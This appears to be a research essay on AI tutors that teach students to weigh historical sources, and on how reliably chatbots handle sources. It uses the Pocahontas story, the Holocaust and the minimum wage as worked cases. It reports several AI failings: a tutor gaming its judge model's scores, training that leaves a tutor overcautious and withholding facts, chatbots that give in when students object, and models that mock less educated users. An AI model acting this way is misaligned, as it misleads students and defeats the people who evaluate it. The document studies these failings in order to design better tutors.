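A harder case is a student who writes "the author might be biased" about every document. A lenient judge would give credit each time. The judge must give no credit for a reason that would fit any document equally well.

For a stronger check, the trainer can change one detail in the documents and ask the same student again. If the preface now says that the publisher printed the whole letter, I.H.'s cut no longer explains the missing rescue, and a student who understood the point should become more doubtful of the story. A student who gives the same judgment and reason either way was reciting. This check provides some of what an answer key would, because the trainer knows which way the student's judgment should move even though nobody can say which final conclusion is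 right.

Some questions would still have right answers that ordinary software can check, such as who published a text, which account came first, and whether two newspapers copied one press release. The new documents should also be obscure, or written for the purpose, because a model playing the student has already been trained on many texts about Pocahontas.

Two parts of PEARL's method would carry over well. Scoring the skills separately and combining the scores at the end would keep the tutor from working only on sourcing, which is probably the easiest skill to improve. Giving no reward for an unfinished lesson would discourage the tutor from asking endless questions. The turn penalty would be a mistake, at least in that form, because a student who goes back to read a preface may well need the extra turns. Each training episode should cover several sets of documents, with the unaided test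 at the end, to bring back fading, though this would take much more computing.

### What counts as a leak

Reported leak rates depend heavily on how a leak is defined. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B leaked the solution in 29 percent of conversations before training, while Macina and colleagues put the same model at 93 percent. Their setups differed in other ways too, but EDUARDO's judge also counts it as a leak when the tutor names the method before the student has tried anything or asks a question that gives away the key step.

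In a lesson on weighing evidence, a tutor should count as leaking when it states an inference that the student is supposed to make and hasn't yet tried to. This includes judging whether Pocahontas rescued John Smith, judging a document ("the 1624 book is unreliable"), and explaining what a fact implies. "Pocahontas was famous by 1624" is background, but "Pocahontas was famous by 1624, which gave Smith a reason to add her" is a leak. The question "Why might Smith want a famous woman in his story?" is also a leak because it gives away the same inference. Offering three possible explanations and asking the student to pick one would be a partial leak.

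The tutor could state facts that the student can't find in the documents, except in a lesson on lateral reading. It could also repeat anything the student has already said, as in HeuristicEdu, and demonstrate the reasoning on a different document. What counts as a leak depends on the lesson, so a judge model would need the lesson's goal as well as the conversation.

### A simulated student who misjudges sources

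Research on real readers supplies plenty of errors for the student to make. It might

- trust a textbook because it seems to have no author,
- remember a detail and forget that it came from a novel,
- count two documents by the same person as independent support,
- accept a web page because of its .org address or its list of references,
- distrust everything on social media, including an organization's own statement,
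- or judge people in 1775 by what happened in 1776.

Each student would start with its own mix of these habits and a strength for each, much as PEARL's students start with levels of mastery. The habits should survive a single correction, because a student who learns that a .org address doesn't make a site reliable may well trust the next site for its professional design.

The difficult choice in simulating a student is how a habit weakens. The designer could write a rule that it weakens when the student examines a document and gets feedback, but not when the tutor merely explains. A tutor trained on such students would ask questions instead of explaining, but only because the designer had assumed that questions work better, so the training would prove nothing about teaching. A better simulator would take its rates of change from records of real lessons, as *HACHIMI-II* does for exam answers.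 The Stanford survey has written responses from thousands of high school students, which would help simulate their errors but not how they change in conversation. Someone would have to record those changes, with consent, in ordinary lessons.

Until then, it would be safer to train against several simulators that learn in different ways and hold one out for testing. Chang and colleagues did something similar when they tested PEARL on simulated students from two other groups, and its gains held up. But all three simulators were language models playing students, so they may share faults.

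### How the training could go wrong

A tutor can learn to raise its scores from the judge model by more than its guidance improves. PEARL's guidance score rose 9.5 points with its own training judge, but only 4.2 with the outside judge. The training judge also ranked PEARL slightly above GPT-5.1 overall, while the outside judge and the teachers ranked it below. In evidence work the scores would be easier to inflate, because good reasoning about sources has a recognizable vocabulary. A tutor could raise its marks by getting students to say "perspective", "bias" and "context" in every answer.

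The judge may also misread the documents. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) uses close readings, including one of a letter by Thomas Forde published in 1660, to show that recent top models misinterpreted historical extracts presented out of context. A judge that grades contextualization should therefore get a page of background written by a historian. Before training, the designers could also test the judge on pairs of answers about Pocahontas that give equally good reasons for opposite conclusions. If it consistently scores one conclusion higher, it is biased, and the tutor will learn the same bias.

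Training can also teach a tutor to withhold too much. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the reward for the student's success and trained on the judges' approval alone, leaks fell to 3.4 percent of conversations, but the student's solve rate rose by only 7.6 points. A history tutor trained that way might refuse to say when Pocahontas died, leaving its student unable to work out why the date of the second book matters. The unaided test partly guards against this, since a student who lacks the facts should do badly on it. The judge could also fail any conversation in which the tutor responds with another question when the student asks for a fact that isn't in the documents.

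## How reliably models handle sources themselves

The tutor described so far supplies facts and leaves the judgment to the student, so a wrong fact from the tutor can mislead even a student who reasons carefully. Suppose it says that Smith published the rescue story in 1614 instead of 1624. In 1614 Pocahontas was alive and had not yet visited England, so a good student would reason that Smith told the story while she could still contradict him, and would count that in his favor. The correct date, which is after her death, is a reason to doubt him.

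### A wrong date in a good account

Werner (2026), a historian in Poznań, came across an error of this kind in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, a study that put five questions from a school textbook to four AI set-ups. These were ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT with instructions to think like an analytical researcher, an AI agent working from the textbook, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads and had the same textbook.

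When asked what a centrally planned economy was and what happened when Stalin introduced it, NotebookLM dated his move away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade, to 1792 instead of 1927. The rest of the account made sense, from the old policy to full planning and its consequences. Werner calls this a hinge-fact failure, because the account depends on the fact but still reads smoothly when the fact is wrong. NotebookLM's answers also sounded the most like a textbook, which gives readers little reason to check them.

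This was a pilot with five questions, and Werner doesn't use the error to rank the systems. The pilot can't show how often such errors happen or where this one came from. Anyone who knows roughly when Stalin lived could easily spot an error of 135 years, but hardly any student would notice a wrong date like 1925.

### Finding the right source

Larger tests give some idea of how often chatbots get facts wrong and why. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected each day's top articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) for two weeks in February 2026. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details, such as which city hosted a round of peace talks. Six chatbots with web search answered the questions, usually within a day of the article's publication.

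Four of the six models got more than 90 percent right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6 percent. GPT-5 got 85 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 percent. But the questions students type don't come with answer options, and when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 33 percent it had found a related source with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3 percent. The sorting is rough because all three models agreed on just over half the cases. Still, the pattern is encouraging for a tutor that already has the documents.

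Some of the answers marked wrong may reflect disagreement between sources. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language reports said 10 to 12 percent. Chatbots gave the English figure and were marked wrong, though it may be right for another year or another way of counting. A student learning corroboration should see both numbers and ask why they differ, and a chatbot that gives only one hides the disagreement.

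### Details that go missing

A model's answer can be true and still leave out important information. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on American elections for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask and five built on false or disputed claims. In June 2026 they put every question to each model in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They compared the answers to the ordinary questions with complete answers they had compiled from official sources.

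In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 percent.

Models can leave out an important exception unless someone asks about it, as they did with Utah's rules on mail ballots. Voters there have to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot, but if they forget, officials can check the signature instead. When asked directly about this rule, models mentioned the signature in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the fallback. So the models usually gave the exception when asked about it, but a beginner wouldn't know to ask. A student who asks whether Smith's 1608 account mentions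 a rescue could get a correct "no" without learning that I.H. cut part of the letter.

The models also gave definite answers where the rules were conditional or had recently changed. In at least one language, every model gave the answer that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope or left it undated, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

The researchers chose states with recent changes and controversies, so the results are probably worse than they would be nationwide. They asked each question only once, and mostly through the developers' programming interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. Error rates also depend on the questions asked. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by Forum AI found that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about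 elections contained at least one factual error.

### Questions built on a mistake

Students often ask questions that contain an error. To test how models handle such questions, Suzgun and colleagues put a small error into each of 100 multiple-choice questions about American and Canadian news. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from the Center for Progressive Reform. They also added a sixth answer choice, that there was not enough information to answer.

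| | Correct on ordinary questions, all regions | Correct on questions with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

Claude often noticed the error in its reasoning but still chose a wrong option. Noticing the error would be more useful in a tutor than the score reflects, provided the tutor tells the student about it.

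Chatbots did much better in two other tests. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of a search engine's results did. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, the models refuted the false claims in 91 percent of their English answers.

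The difference probably arises because fact-checkers had already written about most of the claims in these two tests. The models did worse on vaguer or less-covered claims, and five of the six failed to refute one about ballot collection in North Carolina. The 100 altered questions are a small, English-only sample, and the multiple-choice format pushes a model to pick an answer, so the 19 percent figure is not an estimate of how GPT-5 would do in conversation. But a detail that a 16-year-old misremembers won't have a published fact-check. If a student asks what Smith wrote in 1608 about the two great stones, the tutor has to notice that the stones appear only in the 1624 book. Simply describing them would hide the difference between the two accounts, which the lesson depends on.

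### Citations that don't hold up

Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 53,090 links from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Academic references are less reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 14 to 95 percent of the references from 13 models were invalid, and that online search made no consistent difference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a range of 11 to 57 percent across ten models.

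Invented links are the easier problem because ordinary software can find them. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links as they wrote, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1 percent.

A citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a citation to a page that doesn't exist. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found 11 percent unsupported. About 4 percent conflicted with the cited page, and 7 percent didn't appear in the text that their software could retrieve, which may have missed parts of some pages. The credibility of the source made little difference to how often claims were unsupported. A student who reads laterally and confirms that the cited site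 is reputable has done something useful but still hasn't checked whether the page supports the claim.

The number of citations is no guide to an answer's quality either. On Suzgun and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 cited a source in 98 percent of its answers but ranked fifth of six models in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. In the election audit, the two most accurate models gave 867 and 2,648 citations. An answer with no citations is a warning sign, though, because only a third of those in the audit were complete.

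### Which students get worse answers

Every chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested did worst in Hindi. The chatbots averaged 79 percent accuracy in Hindi, against 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages, and their Hindi answers cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the gap. In the election audit, 55 percent of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent of English ones, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English, though the study tested only ten claims.

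Differences also appear within English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. All three models they tested did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described someone who was both, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. Some of its replies to less educated users also mocked their English.

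These were 2024 models, and the MIT researchers acknowledge that the invented biographies were caricatures. Few students would introduce themselves that way. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which 34 open models answered the same writing requests phrased in more and less fluent English. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but less fluent requests got slightly worse replies. Moving a request up one step on a four-step scale for a quality such as organization or vocabulary raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

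The language gaps are the more serious worry for a tutor. A school should test the tutor in every language its students will use, with questions a teacher can mark. The prompt should include whether a student checks authors unprompted, because the tutor needs to know that, but it should leave out biographical details such as where the student's parents went to school.

### Chatbots that play historical figures

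Some history chatbots answer in the voice of a person from the past. This lets students question a witness, which is good practice in principle, and they may enjoy it more than reading a preface.

Wineburg's seniors trusted a textbook that seemed to have no author. A chatbot that impersonates a historical figure creates a different sourcing problem, because its words seem to come from someone who never wrote them. The problem is especially bad with Pocahontas, who left no writing of her own and whose words we have only through English authors. If a student asks a Pocahontas chatbot whether she saved John Smith, any confident answer is invented testimony on a disputed point.

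A chatbot playing John Smith would probably merge his 1608 and 1624 accounts and hide the contradiction between them. A better design would use two chatbots, one limited to the 1608 text and the other to the 1624 book. Each would quote the passage behind every answer, and the student would cross-examine both. Even then, the chatbots would make up the sentences between the quotations, and the student should know that from the start.

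Asking a model to follow a method seems safer than asking it to play a person. In Werner's pilot, the version of ChatGPT told to think like a researcher separated arguments about values from arguments about facts and pointed out weak ones. A tutor could usefully demonstrate this to students.

### Why chatbots avoid saying "I don't know"

Wineburg and Ziv (2025) argue in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* that chatbots set students a bad example because their training discourages them from admitting ignorance. They draw on a paper by OpenAI researchers, who found that answering "I don't know" earns a model the same score as a wrong answer.

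If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns zero. Any chance of being right therefore makes guessing the better choice. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent.

Wineburg and Ziv's research group also asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student wrote approvingly that it "touches on everything you could think of to ask". Wineburg and Ziv want teachers to ask whether a tool demonstrates the thinking they are trying to teach.

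The argument is right about the incentive but slightly overstates how models behave. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, with no audited data to support them. Still, models in use in mid-2026 gave the overconfident answers about Pennsylvania ballots.

Instructions can improve how a tutor handles sources, but the placement of its warnings also matters. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the figure. A tutor should put such a warning first and make it specific, because "I may make mistakes" under every reply doesn't help the student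 judge a particular one.

The tutor also has to distinguish what it doesn't know from what nobody knows. If a student asks what another colonist wrote about the rescue and the documents don't cover it, the tutor should say it has no source for that. But nobody knows whether the rescue happened, and the student can learn a good deal from working out why.

### What vetted documents and quotations can fix

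The most useful precaution is to give the tutor a fixed set of documents chosen by a teacher. The tutor then doesn't have to search for sources, which is the step where most of the errors in the BBC test began. For the Smith lesson, the set would contain both accounts, I.H.'s preface, and a page of dates written by a historian.

Werner's NotebookLM got the date wrong even with a vetted textbook as its source, so the tutor also needs a check on its output. Ordinary software could compare every year in a reply with the years in the documents and block any reply containing a year that isn't there. This would have caught 1792 if that year wasn't in the textbook chapter, but it would miss a year from the documents attached to the wrong event.

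A fixed set of sources is also only as useful as the sources in it. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial examinations. Historians wrote the questions and detailed marking criteria. The commercial models averaged 20 out of 100 when given retrieved documents and 24 when only prompted to work as professional historians. The researchers attribute the lower score to a shortage of good ancient sources in the collections they searched.

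The models' weakest skill was integrating conflicting views and records, where most met 2 to 12 percent of the criteria. A tutor does something similar when it compares Smith's two books. The result may not carry over to a much-discussed story in English, because it rests on only 97 of nearly 11,000 criteria in a very specialized field, and the best models were competitive with historians on the reasoning questions overall. But a teacher shouldn't assume that a tutor can weigh two contradictory accounts just because it has both.

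Quotations help with this, as long as the student can open the document at the quoted line. Software can confirm that the words appear there exactly, which rules out invented and altered quotations, but it can't confirm what the tutor says about them. Suppose the tutor says that I.H. cut the rescue, and quotes his remark about a part "fit to be private". The quotation is genuine, but I.H. never says what the part contained. Only someone who checks the tutor's claim against the preface will notice the gap, and the student should do that checking.

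A vetted set of sources leaves students nothing to read laterally, so in a lesson on lateral reading, the student should do the searching and the tutor should comment on what the student brings back.

### Asking for the evidence on both sides

Wineburg and Ziv report that Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT checklist, has shown that chatbots can give much better answers when asked to weigh the evidence for and against a claim than when asked whether it is true. These answers more often mention that experts disagree. Caulfield told NPR that it is almost always worth asking a second time and telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and the sources and summarize them.

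This is good advice for anyone checking a claim for their own purposes, though it comes from one expert's experience and not from a controlled trial. In a lesson, a chatbot that has to fill both columns may offer support for a claim that has no evidence behind it. A finished list is also answer leakage if the student is supposed to be gathering the evidence. The request works better after the student has made a list, to find out what is missing.

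### Checking the tutor

Because the tutor will sometimes be wrong, students can practice checking its claims. The Digital Inquiry Group already has a lesson in which students check chatbot claims by reading laterally. A tutor could similarly make a statement about Smith's books and ask the student to find the line that supports it.

Waiting for natural errors won't work well, because good models make too few. If 5 percent of a tutor's claims are wrong, a student who checks ten has about a 60 percent chance of finding no mistakes, and may reasonably stop checking. People who have stopped checking do badly when the AI is wrong, as Bink and colleagues found in their experiment with rigged search summaries.

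The teacher would therefore need to plant errors, after telling students that some statements will be false. One set might be

- "In 1608, Smith says Powhatan gave him plenty of food," which is true,
- "In 1608, Smith describes two great stones," which is false,
- and "I.H. admits that he cut the rescue," which is also false, because he admits only to cutting something.

The true statement keeps students from passing by rejecting everything, as the good charity does in the lateral reading course. The teacher should decide the correct answers in advance, because a model marking its own claims may repeat its mistakes. Students should see the corrections before they leave, so that they don't just remember the false claim about stones. Nobody seems to have tested this exercise, and it could backfire if students decided that the tutor was useless.

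Students will also challenge correct statements, and the tutor should respond by showing them the supporting line in the document. An ordinary chatbot is likely to give in, as plain GPT-4o did in most of Shi and colleagues' simulated conversations. Giving in teaches students that they can change an answer just by objecting.

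## When a tutor should state the conclusion

Nobody knows whether Pocahontas saved John Smith, so a tutor can keep its opinion to itself without misleading the student. But if a student asks whether the Holocaust happened, "What do you think?" is a misleading reply, because it suggests the answer is in doubt. A tutor therefore needs a way to decide which conclusions to state, and when in the conversation to state them.

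### Why the judgment should be the student's own

Althea's design rests partly on an idea that Churina and colleagues take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. People have epistemic agency when their judgments are their own doing. On this view, a system that gives someone a conclusion replaces that person's judgment instead of supporting it, even if the conclusion is correct.

Two students might both doubt the rescue, one because a chatbot told her to and the other because she compared Smith's books, and they would give the same answer on a quiz. If an archivist then found the part of the letter that I.H. cut, and it described the rescue, the student who had compared the books would see that her main reason for doubt was gone. The student who had relied on the chatbot would have to ask it again.

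The other reason to withhold a conclusion is to give students practice. Stating it can teach a student that one claim is false, but Churina and colleagues distinguish this from learning how to check claims. AI assistants do little to encourage that second kind of learning. Churina and colleagues cite tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, who scored assistants on six ways of supporting users' agency. Encouraging learning was one of the weakest areas, and even the best model got less than half the available points.

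Elgin (2025) doesn't want people to think alone, though. *Epistemic Ecology* treats them as agents within a community rather than onlookers. According to New Books Network's *Catherine Elgin, Epistemic Ecology*, they learn to rely on the community's shared standards and also contribute to them, so independence and dependence strengthen each other.

### Why telling can be right

People know most of what they know because someone told them. The philosopher John Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, but he had no evidence of his own for either. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he asks whether such beliefs can be rational.

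Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim without having evidence for the claim itself. Suppose a doctor has evidence for a claim, and a patient has good reason to think that the doctor has done the necessary inquiry. The patient then has good reason to believe the claim too. If this were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig finds absurd. He adds that people who insisted on making up their own minds about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, also argues against self-reliance.

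It can be hard to know whom to trust. Hardwig concedes that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that choosing between doctors who disagree can be "excruciating". He suggests asking other experts about the expert, which is close to what lateral readers do when they search for the American College of Pediatricians. His argument therefore supports teaching students whom to trust as much as it supports giving them answers.

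Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot has not excavated a camp or run a drug trial, so it can only pass on what others found. When a tutor states a conclusion, it should say whose conclusion it is, as in "Historians who have studied the camp records agree that...", so that the student can check that source.

Another reason to state the conclusion is to avoid false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if both sides had a reasonable case. A tutor that asks for the best arguments for and against a round Earth misleads the student about the state of the evidence. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the philosopher of education Michael Hand makes the same complaint about moral questions. He calls it "tantamount to deception" to teach that the case against cheating, for example, is a matter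 of reasonable disagreement.

Students may also need the answer to one question before they can work on another. Someone who doubts that the Holocaust happened can't learn much from a lesson on why people deny it. This is another case of the assistance dilemma, except that the student lacks a conclusion instead of a date.

### What tailored facts do to a belief

The best evidence that stating the conclusion works comes from people who began with false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. They explained why they believed a theory, and the chatbot replied with evidence against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. This contradicts a common view among psychologists that such beliefs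 meet emotional needs and so resist facts.

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversation to see which part mattered. The effect persisted when the chatbot was brief, when it said it wanted to change people's minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

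Telling people only the conclusion also does little. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Some were told only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Others discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it, and a control group chatted about working from home. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 13 points more than the control conversation and 9 points more than the label alone. About half of the effect remained a month later among the 896 people who returned. The conversations worked less well on the most committed believers.

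The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that people shouldn't expect information alone to do much to shift beliefs that tie someone to a family, religion or political group. Still, these experiments strongly support giving the evidence along with the conclusion when a tutor has to correct a student.

Costello and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about skill. The participants changed their minds about a theory they had just discussed, and the researchers didn't test whether they could investigate a new one. Rani and colleagues adapted Costello and colleagues' prompt for their news chatbot. After four weeks, their participants' unaided judgment was no better, and possibly worse.

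People changed their minds only when the chatbot gave them evidence, but they took its word for that evidence, so the vanishing effect doesn't show that they were reasoning well. Someone who accepts a well-chosen false claim does the same thing. According to MIT Sloan, Costello and colleagues warn that the technology could also talk people into conspiracy theories. A student who is learning to weigh evidence has to check some of the facts.

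### Hand's criterion

Hand's epistemic criterion is that teachers should present a question as open only if more than one answer is reasonable. If the evidence settles the question, they should aim for students to see that it does.

The rule is easier to understand next to the alternatives he rejects. Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide for students, sets these out. One is to treat a question as open whenever people disagree about it, but that would make the shape of the Earth an open question, because some people think it is flat. Another is to leave open any private matter in which the state should not interfere. But what people eat is private, and schools still rightly encourage them to eat well.

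A tutor can steer students toward a conclusion without stating it. Hand distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that something is true, from didactic teaching, which works by telling. A mathematics teacher, for example, can know the answer to a problem and guide a class toward it without ever giving it. Settled questions can therefore make good exercises if the answer is hard to find and the students don't know it yet. The criterion determines where the conversation should end up, but the tutor still has to choose when to state the conclusion.

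Hand doesn't mind if a settled question feels open to the class. *Against directive teaching in the moral CoI*, a reply to Hand, accepts that teachers may step in so that students hear the sound arguments, but cautions them against endorsing any and warns that trust may suffer. (A CoI, or community of inquiry, is a class that reasons through a question together.) The worry about trust seems right for a tutor. A student who discovers that the tutor's open-minded questions were leading to a set answer may stop believing it when it says that a question is open. The tutor can avoid this by saying at the start, "Historians agree on the answer, so see whether you can work out why."

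Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith argue that staying neutral on a settled question needn't make students less rational, because students may assume that the teacher wants them to work it out. They prefer "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers say what they think, give their reasons and invite students to look for mistakes.

Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, agrees with them about neutrality but still thinks teachers should apply the criterion to what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong has serious consequences. His example is a smoker who already has cancer when a doctor tells him that smoking causes it. The doctor says the smoker never asked. A tutor should likewise volunteer a conclusion that affects a student's health or safety, even in the middle of an exercise.

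Tillson's other objection matters more for software, because schools can read a chatbot's replies but can't inspect its intentions. Hand defines directive teaching by the teacher's intention, so two teachers could behave identically and only one would be breaking the rule. Tillson wants to look at behavior instead, including small signals such as saying "that's right", nodding, or challenging one student's claim and not another's.

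Hand defended his criterion again in *Revisited* (2026). Even with Tillson's corrections, it is the most useful rule available for a tutor, mainly because it applies to each question separately, and a single topic usually contains questions of each kind.

### Did the Holocaust happen?

Suppose a student types, "I saw a video that said there's no real evidence for the Holocaust. Did it happen?" The tutor should answer before it asks anything: "Yes. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Historians know this from the killers' records, testimony from survivors and perpetrators, and the remains of the camps. What did the video say was missing?"

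The tutor has to give the answer first because some students will read one reply and leave. Doubt about the historical evidence for the Holocaust isn't rare. In Rabb and colleagues' survey, more than a tenth of the initial sample gave some credence to the claim that this evidence is unreliable.

After the tutor states a conclusion, the student can still examine how historians established it. The tutor might show a telegram that the SS officer Hermann Höfle sent to Berlin in January 1943 and that British codebreakers intercepted. It lists 1,274,166 arrivals by the end of 1942, beside the letters L, B, S and T. The tutor would explain that the letters stand for the camps at Lublin, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, since a student could not guess this. Then it would ask who was supposed to read the telegram, whether Höfle had any reason to invent the number, and what kind of source could confirm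 it without relying on the SS.

If the student keeps objecting, the tutor should hold to its conclusion and ask which specific claim the objection rests on. Stock rebuttals will often miss the student's reason, because people's reasons vary so much. When Rabb and colleagues' participants argued that the Holocaust was exaggerated, 48 percent of their claims came up only once. The tutor also shouldn't open by calling the student's question dangerous. A label like that, with no explanation, did little in the experiment, and a 15-year-old who has just watched a video may only be curious.

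### Why do Smith's accounts differ?

Here the tutor should ask first. At the start, it only needs to state which two books the student is comparing and that historians disagree about why the books differ. This isn't answer leakage, because the student still has to find every explanation.

An open question can have wrong answers. If a student suggests that Smith left out the rescue because he hadn't yet met Pocahontas in 1608, the tutor should say that this can't be right and ask the student to find her in the 1608 text, which describes her visiting the fort. Several other explanations fit both books, and a careful reader could favor any of them.

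Once the student has reached a conclusion, the tutor can set out the explanations the student missed, with the best evidence for each. If the student asks which one the tutor finds most likely, it can say so. According to Tillson, Hand doesn't oppose teachers sharing a view on an open question, as long as they aren't trying to win students over. Warnick and Smith's soft-directive approach suits this stage. The tutor might say that exaggeration is easier to defend than outright invention, then give the strongest objection, that nobody can say what I.H. removed.

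### Should the government raise the minimum wage?

A policy dispute mixes facts with values, and the tutor should treat the two differently. Suppose a student who has read the article on minimumwage.com is writing an essay on whether to raise the minimum wage. The tutor would first ask what the student needs to know before deciding. The student might want to know who earns the minimum now, whether raising it would eliminate jobs, and what happened in Denmark.

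The tutor should state settled facts. Denmark, for example, has no legal minimum wage because unions and employers negotiate pay. If a student writes that Denmark's minimum wage law destroyed jobs, the tutor should correct the mistake, whichever side of the debate it helps. Economists disagree about how many jobs, if any, a given rise in the minimum wage would eliminate, so the tutor should say that this factual question is open and help the student look at who produced each estimate. But in a lesson on lateral reading, the tutor would leave the student to find out who is behind a website.

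Next the tutor asks about values. Would a minimum wage rise be worth it if many workers got better pay and a few ended up without jobs? Evidence can't settle that, though it can change the estimates of how many workers would gain and how many would lose. After the student answers, the tutor gives the strongest argument against their position, and it should argue equally hard whichever position they take.

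An AI tutor shouldn't say how it would vote, even if the student asks. A teacher who shares a political opinion is one adult among many in a student's life, and the student knows something about her. But an AI tutor with a slight political bias would bring it to thousands of classrooms at once. The tutor can explain that the answer depends on how the student weighs the gains and losses, and then offer to test the student's reasons.

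### Who decides what is settled

A politically neutral tutor treats reasonable positions alike. This is harder to check than whether the tutor states an opinion, because a tutor can favor one side by asking only the other for evidence, and a single conversation would not reveal the pattern. A school could test for this by submitting pairs of paragraphs that argue equally well for and against a higher minimum wage, then counting the challenges and compliments each side gets.

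A tutor should state settled facts even when a political party disputes them. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, whose work Tillson discusses, suggest that it sometimes makes sense to treat a political question as open if it is actively debated in politics. This test works well for the minimum wage, but as a general rule it would let a party reopen a settled factual question just by denying the answer.

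Hand's criterion avoids that problem but requires someone to judge which answers are reasonable. In applying it, he examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are acceptable. Many religious parents would say that he had settled the question in his own favor. Political philosophers known as public reason liberals would have public schools teach as true only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, rejects this limit and wants schools to match students' confidence in a claim to its credibility.

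Expert consensus is a workable test for when a tutor should state a factual conclusion. Tillson recommends it for teachers because they mostly know things secondhand, and a chatbot's knowledge is at least as secondhand. The test can fail, as when Darwin was right about evolution while biologists were still arguing about it, and a tutor that followed the consensus would have called the question open. That mistake is less harmful than teaching a false theory as fact, and the tutor can correct it once experts agree. Moral questions have no comparable body of experts, so the tutor should state a moral conclusion only where hardly anyone would seriously dispute it, such as that slavery was wrong.

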